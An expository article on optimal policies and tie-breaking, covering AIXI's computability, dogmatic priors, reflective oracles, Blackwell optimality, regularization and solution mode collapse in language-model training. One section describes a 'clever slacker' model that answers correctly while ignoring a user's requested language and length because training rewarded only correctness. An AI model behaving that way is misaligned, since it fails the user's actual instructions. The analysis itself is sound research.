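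If β is worth 1, α is worth the total probability of the inputs on which program n halts. The two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input. An agent that takes α when they tie and β otherwise therefore reveals whether any given program halts on every input, which no limit-computable function can do. If the program halts on every input except 20, α is worse by less than one part in two million, but the agent must still take β.

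This difficulty depends on the tie-breaking rule as well as on the values. If the rule favored β, the agent could take β every time, because α is never better.

The result shows that an optimal policy chosen by a fixed rule can fail to be limit computable in a specially built environment. It does not establish this for AIXI in general. For AIXI itself, Leike and Hutter prove it only for some choices of the universal machine (the computer on which program lengths are measured) and only under Hutter's original definition of value, which causes a separate problem.

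### Environments that may end

Some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. AIXI's hypotheses therefore include environments that may end, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

Hutter originally defined the value of a policy by adding up the rewards until step m, counting only histories that last until step m, and letting m grow without limit. If the environment ends, this definition excludes all the rewards the agent received before the end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while β gives 0.01 and the environment then continues forever without rewards. The original definition gives α a value of 0, so the agent takes β. Leike and Hutter describe the definition as conditioning on surviving forever.

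The definition also makes values harder to compute. Increasing m can add new rewards or remove old ones, so the partial results may rise and fall. For some universal machines, even a nearly optimal policy under this definition is not limit computable.

Leike and Hutter fix this by counting each reward, weighted by the probability that the agent receives it, even if the environment ends later. Because rewards are never negative, extending the horizon then never lowers the sum. The resulting values are limit computable, and the agent in the example correctly takes α.

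This repair treats the end of the percepts as the agent's death, after which it receives nothing. Wyeth and Hutter question that reading, because a program that stops may merely be failing to predict what comes next. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst possible continuation. If a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, so both readings give the same value.

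They can differ if every reward is positive. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing percepts mean death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

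If missing probability represents ignorance and the worst possible reward is 1, the agent counts 1 for every missing reward, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. The best policy therefore depends on how the designer interprets missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it equals a chance of death, but they add that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst possible reward.

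### Accepting nearly optimal actions

An agent that only has to come within ε of the best value does not need to detect exact ties. Leike and Hutter's version compares rounded values. For ε = 0.1, it uses the grid 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 1 and replaces each action's value with the lowest grid point less than 0.05 away. It then takes the action with the highest rounded value, using a fixed order to choose if several actions share that value.

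Finding the rounded values requires only finitely many comparisons between an action's value and a fixed fraction. A program can settle each comparison in the limit, so its recommended action eventually stops changing. Comparing the exact values directly doesn't guarantee this, because any of infinitely many fractions might lie between them.

Suppose two actions are worth 0.52 and 0.54. Both values round down to 0.50, so the fixed order decides, and the agent may take the worse action. If the values are 0.549 and 0.551, they round down to 0.50 and 0.55, and the agent takes the better action even though the difference is much smaller. The agent's choice at a near-tie therefore depends on the grid, the fixed order and the true values.

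Small losses at successive steps add up, so the tolerance for a single choice must be smaller than the tolerance for the whole policy. Leike and Hutter also let ε shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. The agent's value then approaches the optimum, and the agent remains limit computable because the tolerance is positive at every step.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
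|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with the repaired value | not computable; the known bounds do not settle limit computability | limit computable |
| AIXI with the original value | not limit computable for some universal machines | not limit computable for some universal machines |

In the first row, the known environment and the discount weights must be computable. In the second row, "limit computable" cannot always be improved to "computable". Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which every policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value solves the halting problem. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever and the other gives a reward of 1 forever only if a given program halts, so a tolerance of 1/9 is too small to make both acceptable.

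### Bad choices of the universal machine

Program lengths depend on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal machine. The choice of machine matters little for prediction. It changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the predictor sees the correct answer after each guess and can correct its bias. But AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior keeps it from trying something, it may never find out that the prior was wrong.

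Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give two extreme examples, one of which is a prior under which all policies tie. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine that defines the prior attaches a string of m random bits to each program and swaps the agent's actions at each step whose bit is 1. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment receives a random action whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

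Such a machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits. It also works only for the lifetime it was built for. If the agent cares about later steps, its actions in those steps can matter again.

The other example makes an arbitrary computable policy π uniquely optimal. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, and call the result a *dogmatic prior*. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the added environment, so it expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from deviating. It therefore follows π as long as π's expected reward in ξ is above 0.01.

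Experience does not weaken this belief, because the two environments make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so their relative weights never change. For example, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. This policy earns an average reward of 1/3, although random guessing would earn 1/2. If AIXI considered only the next reward, it would succeed at predicting the sequence, because later punishment could not affect its choice.

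Requiring machines to simulate a trusted machine with few extra bits does not help much to exclude dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the machine that makes AIXI dogmatic needs only seven extra bits to simulate the trusted one. The number of extra bits the trusted machine needs to simulate that machine depends mainly on how complicated π and the trusted machine are. The requirement also leaves open which machine to trust.

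These results also affect the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of machine intelligence that rates a policy by its value in ξ. AIXI gets the highest score if it and the measure use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that limits program length and computing time. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

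### Can a criterion do without a prior?

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion does not depend on the weights given to the environments. AIXI satisfies it, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does over the class of all computable environments.

For any policy π, the proof constructs environments that favor it. If another policy π′ does better than π in some environment, there is a history after which the two first take different actions. A second environment can reproduce the percepts of this history and then give rewards of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment, π does better than π′. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action. Hence no policy can do at least as well as π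 everywhere and better somewhere.

Pareto optimal policies can have different expected rewards under a fixed prior. If one has an expected reward of 0.9 and another 0.1, AIXI would reject the second. Pareto optimality does not rule it out because the criterion does not weigh environments against each other. A stricter criterion would remove the surplus of Pareto optimal policies, but it would need a way to weigh environments, such as a prior. Under the prior that randomizes the agent's actions, every policy has the same expected reward. To break such a tie, a designer needs something other than expected reward.

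Another approach is to require the agent to learn to act optimally in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the gap between its future value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. They prove that if the discount weights are computable, no policy meets this standard in all deterministic computable environments.

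For the proof, suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". Now change the environment so that, after this point, a sufficiently long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". Everything the agent sees is the same as in the original environment, so it never discovers this reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best achievable value.

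A weaker standard requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent can keep exploring as long as it does so less and less often. Some policy meets this standard when the discount factor γ is constant, but none does with discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), because the agent looks further ahead as time passes and needs ever longer experiments. No deterministic computable policy meets the standard under any discount weights, since an environment can simulate the policy and reward only deviations from it. Leike and Hutter later constructed a limit-computable policy that meets it for suitable weights, including those of a constant γ.

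AIXI does not meet the weaker standard because it stops exploring too early. But meeting the standard is not always desirable. An agent that enters an inescapable trap meets it from then on, since nothing it could do there would be better. Leike and Hutter add that exploring enough may require an agent to take actions it knows to be dangerous.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI is not among its own hypotheses about the world, because it is not computable. This matters when the environment contains other agents like it. If each agent predicts the others by simulating them, the simulations never end. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to solve this problem.

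An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output α with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. If T sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.

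*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example why the oracle needs random answers. A program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output α with probability greater than 1/2. It then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output β, and if it always answered no, the program would always output α, so either answer would be wrong.

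Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability x, so the program outputs α with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and if it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. We have just ruled out both. So x must be 1/2, which makes the probability of α exactly 1/2, and the oracle may then randomize.

The same freedom lets an agent choose an optimal action without testing for a tie. Let V(α) and V(β) be the actions' values, both between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs α with probability

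½(1 + V(α) − V(β))

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If the values differ, the answer identifies the better action. If they are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and either answer leads to an optimal action. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

The agent thus leaves tie-breaking to the oracle, whose choice affects other agents. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 showed heads more than half the time, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then do better with tails. The same reasoning applies to every other imbalance, so in a single round, consistent predictions require both players to show each side with probability 1/2. Both are then indifferent between heads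 and tails, but the oracle must still break their ties with probability exactly 1/2 for each side.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the *grain of truth problem*, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player who updates probabilities can learn to predict the others if its beliefs give their actual strategies positive probability, a "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategies for players with beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies is too small, because the best response to uncertainty about them need not be computable.

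The set of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle is large enough, because it contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the set, an optimal strategy. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and with such an oracle these strategies are limit computable too. The optimal strategies are exactly optimal under the players' beliefs, not just within ε, because the oracle completes the missing probabilities and handles the ties. As with AIXI, the theorem assumes discounting, which also excludes the undiscounted button of the procrastination paradox.

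Wyeth and colleagues prove that when players with suitable beliefs over this set repeat a known game forever, they eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. The proof fills a gap in a 2016 version of the work by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. All the players must have access to the same reflective oracle. Even a limit-computable oracle provides no signal that its current answer is final, so nobody can run these strategies exactly.

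If the players don't know the game either, the convergence result instead covers agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. For every ε > 0, the probability that its policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. Agents that maximize expected reward under their beliefs have no comparable guarantee because, as with a dogmatic prior, they may consider exploration too dangerous to try.

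## What decides between equally good policies, and how stable is the decision?

An agent with several optimal policies can follow only one. A solver may take the first action on its list, a learning algorithm may keep whichever solution it finds first, or a designer may add a second criterion. In most of these cases, a very small change in the rewards can reverse the choice.

### Where ties come from

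Many ties arise because the reward does not depend on some feature of behavior. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that every probability distribution over the correct responses is then optimal. The model may always give the same short solution, always give the same long one, or choose at random among a thousand solutions. The paper uses this result to explain mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same response every time. But the proof shows only that collapsed policies are among the optimal ones. The reward does not favor them over the others, so a collapse must have some other cause, such as the training method.

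*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) states that many optimal policies exist in generic MDPs. This depends on what counts as generic. If every reward in a finite discounted MDP were drawn at random from a continuous range, an exact tie would have probability 0. But ties are common in the MDPs people write, because designers reward few features and use few distinct numbers, often only 0 and 1.

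Such a tie can lead to a worse policy if the designer cares about the ignored feature. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) divides the reward a designer wants into a part used in training and a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training part, but in some state the agent can reach, another tied action would do better on the missing part. Switching to that action would increase the missing part of the reward without reducing the training part, so the original policy is suboptimal for the full reward.

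Ties also arise when the objective is a long-run average, because no finite stretch of rewards affects it. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example in which the agent makes a single choice among three actions. The rewards that follow are

- action 1: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …
- action 2: 0, 6, −8, 0, 0, …
- action 3: 0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, 0, …

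All three have a long-run average of 0, although action 1 brings in 1 overall and action 2 loses 2.

### Bias, n-discount and Blackwell optimality

The obvious remedy is to compare the tied policies by what the average leaves out. The long-run average is also called the *gain*. The *bias* of a policy adds up the amounts by which its expected rewards exceed its gain:

bias = E[(r₀ − gain) + (r₁ − gain) + (r₂ − gain) + …].

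If the running sums keep oscillating, one takes their average instead. In the example the gain is 0, so the biases are the total rewards, which are 1, −2 and 8/9. A bias-optimal agent takes action 1.

Biases can tie as well. The reward streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. To separate such cases, *n-discount optimality* compares discounted values as γ approaches 1 and magnifies the differences. A policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every starting state s and every other policy π′,

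lim (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ [V_π(s) − V_π′(s)] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

With n = −1, this multiplies the difference by 1 − γ and compares gains. With n = 0 it compares biases, and each higher n magnifies smaller differences. The two streams above differ in value by 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)². The scaled difference tends to 0 for n = 0 and n = 1 but to 1 for n = 2, so the first stream ranks higher. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure as an ordered list of goals, with the highest gain first, then the highest bias, then each further term in turn.

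A policy that passes the test for every n is *Blackwell-optimal*, which means that it is optimal for every discount factor from some γ₀ < 1 upwards. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and that it can be stationary. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof:

1. The values of a stationary policy solve a system of linear equations, one for each state, whose coefficients contain γ. The solution is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
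2. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is also such a ratio. Either it is zero for every γ, or it is zero for only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many stationary policies without randomization and finitely many states, so there are finitely many discount factors at which two policies change places. One of these is the largest, and it is below 1.
4. Beyond it, the order of the policies no longer changes. A policy that is optimal for one such γ stays optimal for all higher ones.

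The third step of the argument fails for the waiting problem, in which the payment 1 − 1/t grows with the time step t. Stopping at step t and stopping at step t + 1 reverse in rank at γ = 1 − 1/t². There are infinitely many of these points and they approach 1, so none is the largest.

In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out that the finite argument also divides the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The argument fails for an agent that dislikes risk and maximizes (1/θ) ln E[exp(θS)], where S is its discounted total reward and θ is negative. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, and this agent cares less about risk when the stakes are small, so its best action can depend on the date. There are then infinitely many candidate policies to compare instead of finitely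 many.

Having finitely many states also doesn't guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy if the agent cannot see which state it is in. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002), in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, show this with an agent that starts in a bad state and never receives any information. "Try" pays nothing and moves the agent from the bad state to the good one with probability 1/2. "Collect" pays 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. If the agent tries ten times and then always collects, its long-run average is 1,023/1,024, and an eleventh try would improve it. If it tries at stages 1, 2, 4, 8, … and collects at all others, its long-run average is 1. But for γ close enough to 1, it would gain by making one of the later tries a stage earlier, so this policy is not Blackwell-optimal either, and neither is any other. Rosenberg and colleagues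 prove that in finite problems of this kind, for every ε > 0, some policy has a discounted average reward within ε of the best for all γ close enough to 1.

Blackwell optimality resolves only ties that depend on when rewards arrive. If two correct answers both receive a reward of 1 at the same step, their values are equal for every γ, and no n separates them. The rewards do not reflect the difference between the answers, so a criterion computed from those rewards cannot take it into account.

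### How close to 1 must the discount factor be?

Solving the discounted problem with a high γ may not give a Blackwell-optimal policy. In the example with three actions, action 1 is best for γ up to 1/4, action 2 between 1/4 and 1/2, and action 1 again from 1/2 onwards. But at γ = 3/4, action 3 ties with action 1 at a value of 1, so a solver that uses this γ may return action 3, which is not Blackwell-optimal.

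Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the value of γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 3/4 here, and they note that earlier work often confused it with the threshold for a single policy, which is 1/2. They also prove a general bound on it. For three states, with all probabilities and rewards multiples of 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy if 1 − γ is about 4 × 10⁻⁵². Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot distinguish such a γ from 1. This is a worst-case bound, and exact methods can still use it to find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. But a learning agent that does not know the process cannot calculate the bound, and *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) identifies choosing γ as the main difficulty of this approach.

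Even a high enough γ may not help if the agent accepts small errors. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward at every step, or walk a long way without reward to a place with a much larger one. Suppose staying pays 0.01 per step, and the other place is 100 steps away and pays 1 per step. Then

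staying is worth 0.01/(1 − γ), and leaving is worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ).

Leaving is better if γ is above about 0.95499, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy. At γ = 0.955, leaving is worth 0.2224 and staying 0.2222. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may therefore return "stay", whose long-run average is 0.01, compared with 1 for leaving. Denis proves that for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a process in which a policy within ε of the Blackwell-optimal one does not even have the best long-run average.

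Raising γ solves the problem when the process is known. At γ = 0.99, leaving is worth 36.6 and staying only 1. But the γ required depends on the distance and both rewards. If the designer knows only two of these three numbers, no single γ is high enough for every value of the third.

Denis also ran experiments with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that comes within a chosen tolerance of the optimum with high probability. When γ was above the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰ and the tolerance was 0.05, the agent settled on the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion samples each. When γ was about 0.003 higher and the tolerance was 0.1, the agent learned the Blackwell-optimal policy in all five runs. The tolerance did not guarantee this result, because the two policies differed in value by only about 0.0025 at the state where the agent had to choose.

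### Berge's maximum theorem

In these examples, two policies have nearly the same value but behave very differently. A theorem Claude Berge proved in 1959 describes in general how a maximum and its maximizers respond to small changes in the objective. Suppose the value depends continuously on both the option and a parameter, such as a price or a table of rewards, and the same compact set of options is always available. Then the highest value changes continuously with the parameter, and the set of maximizers is *upper hemicontinuous*. Here, this means that if a sequence of parameters converges, and the maximizers chosen at those parameters converge to some option, then that option is a maximizer at the limiting parameter.

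A small change cannot make a clearly inferior option the best one, but it can remove options from the set of maximizers. Suppose action A is worth 0 and action B is worth x. The highest value is the larger of 0 and x, which changes continuously as x passes through 0. The best action is A when x is negative, B when x is positive, and either when x = 0. If x rises from 0 to 0.001, A drops out of the set. When there is only one maximizer, it changes continuously as long as it remains unique.

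Xu applies the theorem to discounted processes in which the parameter is the whole reward function. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than δ, then no Q(s, a) changes by more than

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the rewards can therefore change these values by at most 0.1.

With finitely many actions, let g be the gap in value between the best action in a state and the next best. If the rewards change by less than g(1 − γ)/2, each action's value changes by less than g/2, so the best action stays the best. With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, this margin is 0.0005. When two actions tie for best, g is 0 and there is no margin.

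### Every selection rule jumps at a tie

Suppose that finitely many actions, and at least two, tie for the best in some state s₀. Xu proves that any rule for picking one of them without randomizing is then discontinuous: some arbitrarily small change in the rewards forces the rule to pick a different action. One might try to prove this by raising the reward of a rival action and following the effects through the whole process. The proof avoids that work by changing the values first and then finding rewards that produce them:

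1. Let a₁ be the action that the rule picks and a₂ another tied action. Raise Q(s₀, a₂) by a small amount δ and leave the values of the other tied actions unchanged. (If states or actions vary continuously, spread the increase smoothly over the neighborhood of s₀ and a₂.)
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the rewards: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max over b of Q(s′, b). The new values satisfy the equation with these rewards, and it has only one bounded solution, so they are the optimal values.
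3. On the right-hand side, the first term has changed by at most δ and the second by at most γδ. No reward has therefore changed by more than (1 + γ)δ.
4. Action a₂ is now the only best action in s₀, so the rule must pick it.

Since δ can be as small as one likes, no restriction on the size of the change prevents the jump.

Randomizing reduces the jump but does not remove it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. If a rule chooses uniformly among m tied actions, a₂ has probability 1/m before the change and 1 after it, so the distribution moves by

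1 − 1/m = (m − 1)/m.

When a policy chooses uniformly at random among m tied actions, a small change to the objective in favor of one action moves the distribution by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance. This is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. No other tie-breaking rule does better in the worst case, because any distribution over m actions gives at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less, and a small change in favor of that action moves the distribution by at least (m − 1)/m.

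The jump barely affects value, since the old action is now only slightly worse than the new one. It still matters if the actions differ in some way that the reward ignores, and Xu argues that such jumps explain several failures of trained language models. An agent could keep its old action until another was better by, say, 0.01, but it would still switch abruptly at that threshold.

Designers can also use the jump, because by the same construction a small additional reward can make any chosen member of a tie the only best action. Xu mentions a bonus for answers in a required format and a penalty for long answers, which favors the shortest of several correct ones. The bonus must be small compared with the differences the designer wants to preserve. If it is at most b per step, it can add up to b/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 0.01 per step can outweigh a loss of nearly 1 in the original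 objective.

### Entropy and KL regularization

A third approach changes the objective so that it never has ties. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy π departs from a reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)].

It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise. For a single decision, KL regularization maximizes

Σ π(a)r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

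where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In the training of language models, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

The only maximizer is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into

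β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is 0 if π = π* and negative otherwise. The optimum therefore takes the reference policy's proportions and, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it, tilts them exponentially by the reward.

*Entropy regularization* is closely related to a KL penalty. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), is highest when all actions are equally likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favors actions that are likely under the reference policy. If the reference is uniform, that second term is the same for every policy, so only the entropy bonus affects which policy is chosen.

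For example, suppose the reference policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Without the penalty, any split of probability between the first two actions is optimal. With β = 0.1, the three actions have weights 0.7e¹⁰, 0.2e¹⁰ and 0.1, which normalize to probabilities of about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.000005. The first two actions keep their ratio of 7 to 2 because their equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

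Adding a bonus of 0.01 to the second action's reward multiplies that action's weight by exp(0.01/β), so the effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to β.

| β | Second action, no bonus | Second action, with bonus | Third action, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.222 | 0.437 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.222 | 0.9998 | almost 0 |

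The bonus barely changes the policy at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it raises the second action's probability from under a quarter to almost 1. The policy is continuous in the rewards for every positive β, but the change looks more like a jump as β gets smaller.

Xu proves a bound for entropy regularization over many steps. If no reward changes by more than δ, then the policy in each state moves by at most

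δ/(2β(1 − γ))

in total variation. The same argument works with a KL penalty, because the reference policy multiplies the weights by factors that do not depend on the rewards. For a single decision with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05, and the actual change in the example is about 0.018. With γ = 0.99, the rewards would have to change 100 times less for the same guarantee. With β = 0.001, the limit for the single decision is 5, which guarantees nothing, since total variation never exceeds 1.

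### The price of a stable choice

Regularization makes the policy more stable but gives up some reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, the regularized optimum does too, even for bad actions. In the example, the agent takes the worthless third action 3.9% of the time at β = 1. Reducing β makes this rarer but leaves the policy more sensitive to small changes in the rewards. At β = 0.1, an agent facing the same choice 1,000 times still has about a 0.5% chance of taking the third action at least once.

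The loss of expected reward is at most β ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy takes one of the best actions, because the agent could have used the reference policy restricted to those actions at a penalty of exactly β ln(1/p). The loss is small if the reference policy usually takes one of the best actions, as it does here with p = 0.9. But if only one response in a million from the reference policy earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, then with β = 0.1 the regularized policy gives that best response only about 2% of the time.

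The reference policy also breaks ties. Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that leads to the optimal policy closest to the original model. If the original model wrote seven long answers for every two short ones, and both kinds are equally correct, the trained model keeps that ratio, whatever the value of β. A designer who wanted a different ratio would have to change the reference policy or reward one length more than the other.

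### When one choice affects later ones

Jhaveri and colleagues prove that a finite discounted process has exactly one optimal policy for each positive β. As β shrinks to zero, these policies converge to the optimal policy with the smallest total discounted KL penalty. Over several steps, this limit need not keep the reference policy's proportions in each state. For example, in a simulation with three states and a uniform reference, the policy settled on one of two tied actions.

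A simple example shows why. An agent first enters room A or room B and stays there forever. Each room has two buttons. In room A both buttons pay 1 at every step. In room B one button pays 1 and the other pays 0. With γ = 0.9, both rooms are worth the same reward, and the reference policy chooses uniformly everywhere. In room A the agent can follow the reference at no cost. In room B it must almost always press the same button, which carries a KL penalty of ln 2 at each step. Seen from the start, these penalties add up to

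(0.9 + 0.81 + …) ln 2 = 9 ln 2.

As β approaches zero, the agent's odds of choosing room A therefore approach 2⁹, or 512, to 1. Both rooms offer the same reward and the reference policy is equally likely to choose either, but the penalty is lower for the room that leaves the agent more freedom to act at random.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose removing this side effect by calculating the action values with a weaker penalty σ and then choosing actions with a stronger one, τ, where σ/τ goes to zero as τ does. For τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, the agent in the example enters room A with probability 0.516 instead of 0.998. In the limit, the policy in each state is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. If the reference is uniform, all tied actions are equally likely, as under the uniform rule, and a small change in the rewards can again move the limiting policy by (m − 1)/m.

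## How can tie-breaking produce behaviour that nobody specified?

If training rewards a language model only for correctness, all correct answers tie. The trained model still writes at some typical length and in some language, so something else must determine both, such as its earlier training, the learning algorithm or a small extra term in the reward. Ties also matter in two theoretical debates, one about agents that should not care whether people shut them down and one about what most optimal policies do.

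### Correct solutions with equal rewards

Xu calls a model a "clever slacker" if it answers correctly but ignores the user's other instructions. Suppose a user wants an answer in French of at most 100 words. If training rewards only correctness, a correct 500-word answer in English gets the same reward as the answer the user wanted. A lucky guess with an invented justification also gets the same reward as a sound argument.

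Xu writes that the model takes the path of least resistance, but a reward for correctness does not penalize effort. To explain the model's behavior, we need to find what favored one optimal policy over the others.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide the clearest evidence. They wrote problems with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph so that connected points differ, and programs that check both whether an answer is correct and which solution it gives. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem give different solutions. Then they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three learning algorithms in five kinds of problem, using five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python problems, the model found more than one solution to 73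 of 128 test problems before training and to as few as 22 afterwards.

The model could become more accurate without this narrowing. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, both accuracy and diversity rose. A more varied policy could therefore earn at least as much reward, but the ordinary algorithm did not find it.

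Their explanation is a feedback loop. A solution that the model already gives slightly more often appears in more of the training samples, so training reinforces it more, and it becomes more common still. Three possible answers are enough to show this. Suppose a softmax policy gives probability 0.3 to the correct answer A, 0.2 to the correct answer B and 0.5 to a wrong answer. Let P be the total probability of the correct answers, which is also the expected reward. The slope of P with respect to the score θᵢ of a correct answer i is

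pᵢ(1 − P).

A's score therefore rises 1.5 times as fast as B's at the start, although both answers earn the same reward. If training follows the slope in very small steps, exp(−θ_A) and exp(−θ_B) fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays fixed. The odds of A to B are exp(−θ_B)/exp(−θ_A), and they grow without limit as exp(−θ_A) approaches zero.

| Accuracy | Odds of A to B | Effective number of solutions |
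|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 4.8 to 1 | 1.58 |
| 99.99% | 38 to 1 | 1.13 |

The last column uses a measure from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the exponential of the entropy of the correct solutions. It equals 2 if the policy gives both solutions equally often and 1 if the policy gives only one. The measure ignores wrong answers, so it tracks narrowing among correct answers separately from learning to be correct. A policy that kept the original odds of 1.5 to 1 would earn the same reward in every row.

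*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the way algorithms optimize the objective. In the example, both explanations involve the factor pᵢ, which makes the slope of expected reward steeper for whichever answer is more common, even though expected reward does not rank A above B. The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, which cancels pᵢ and makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely.

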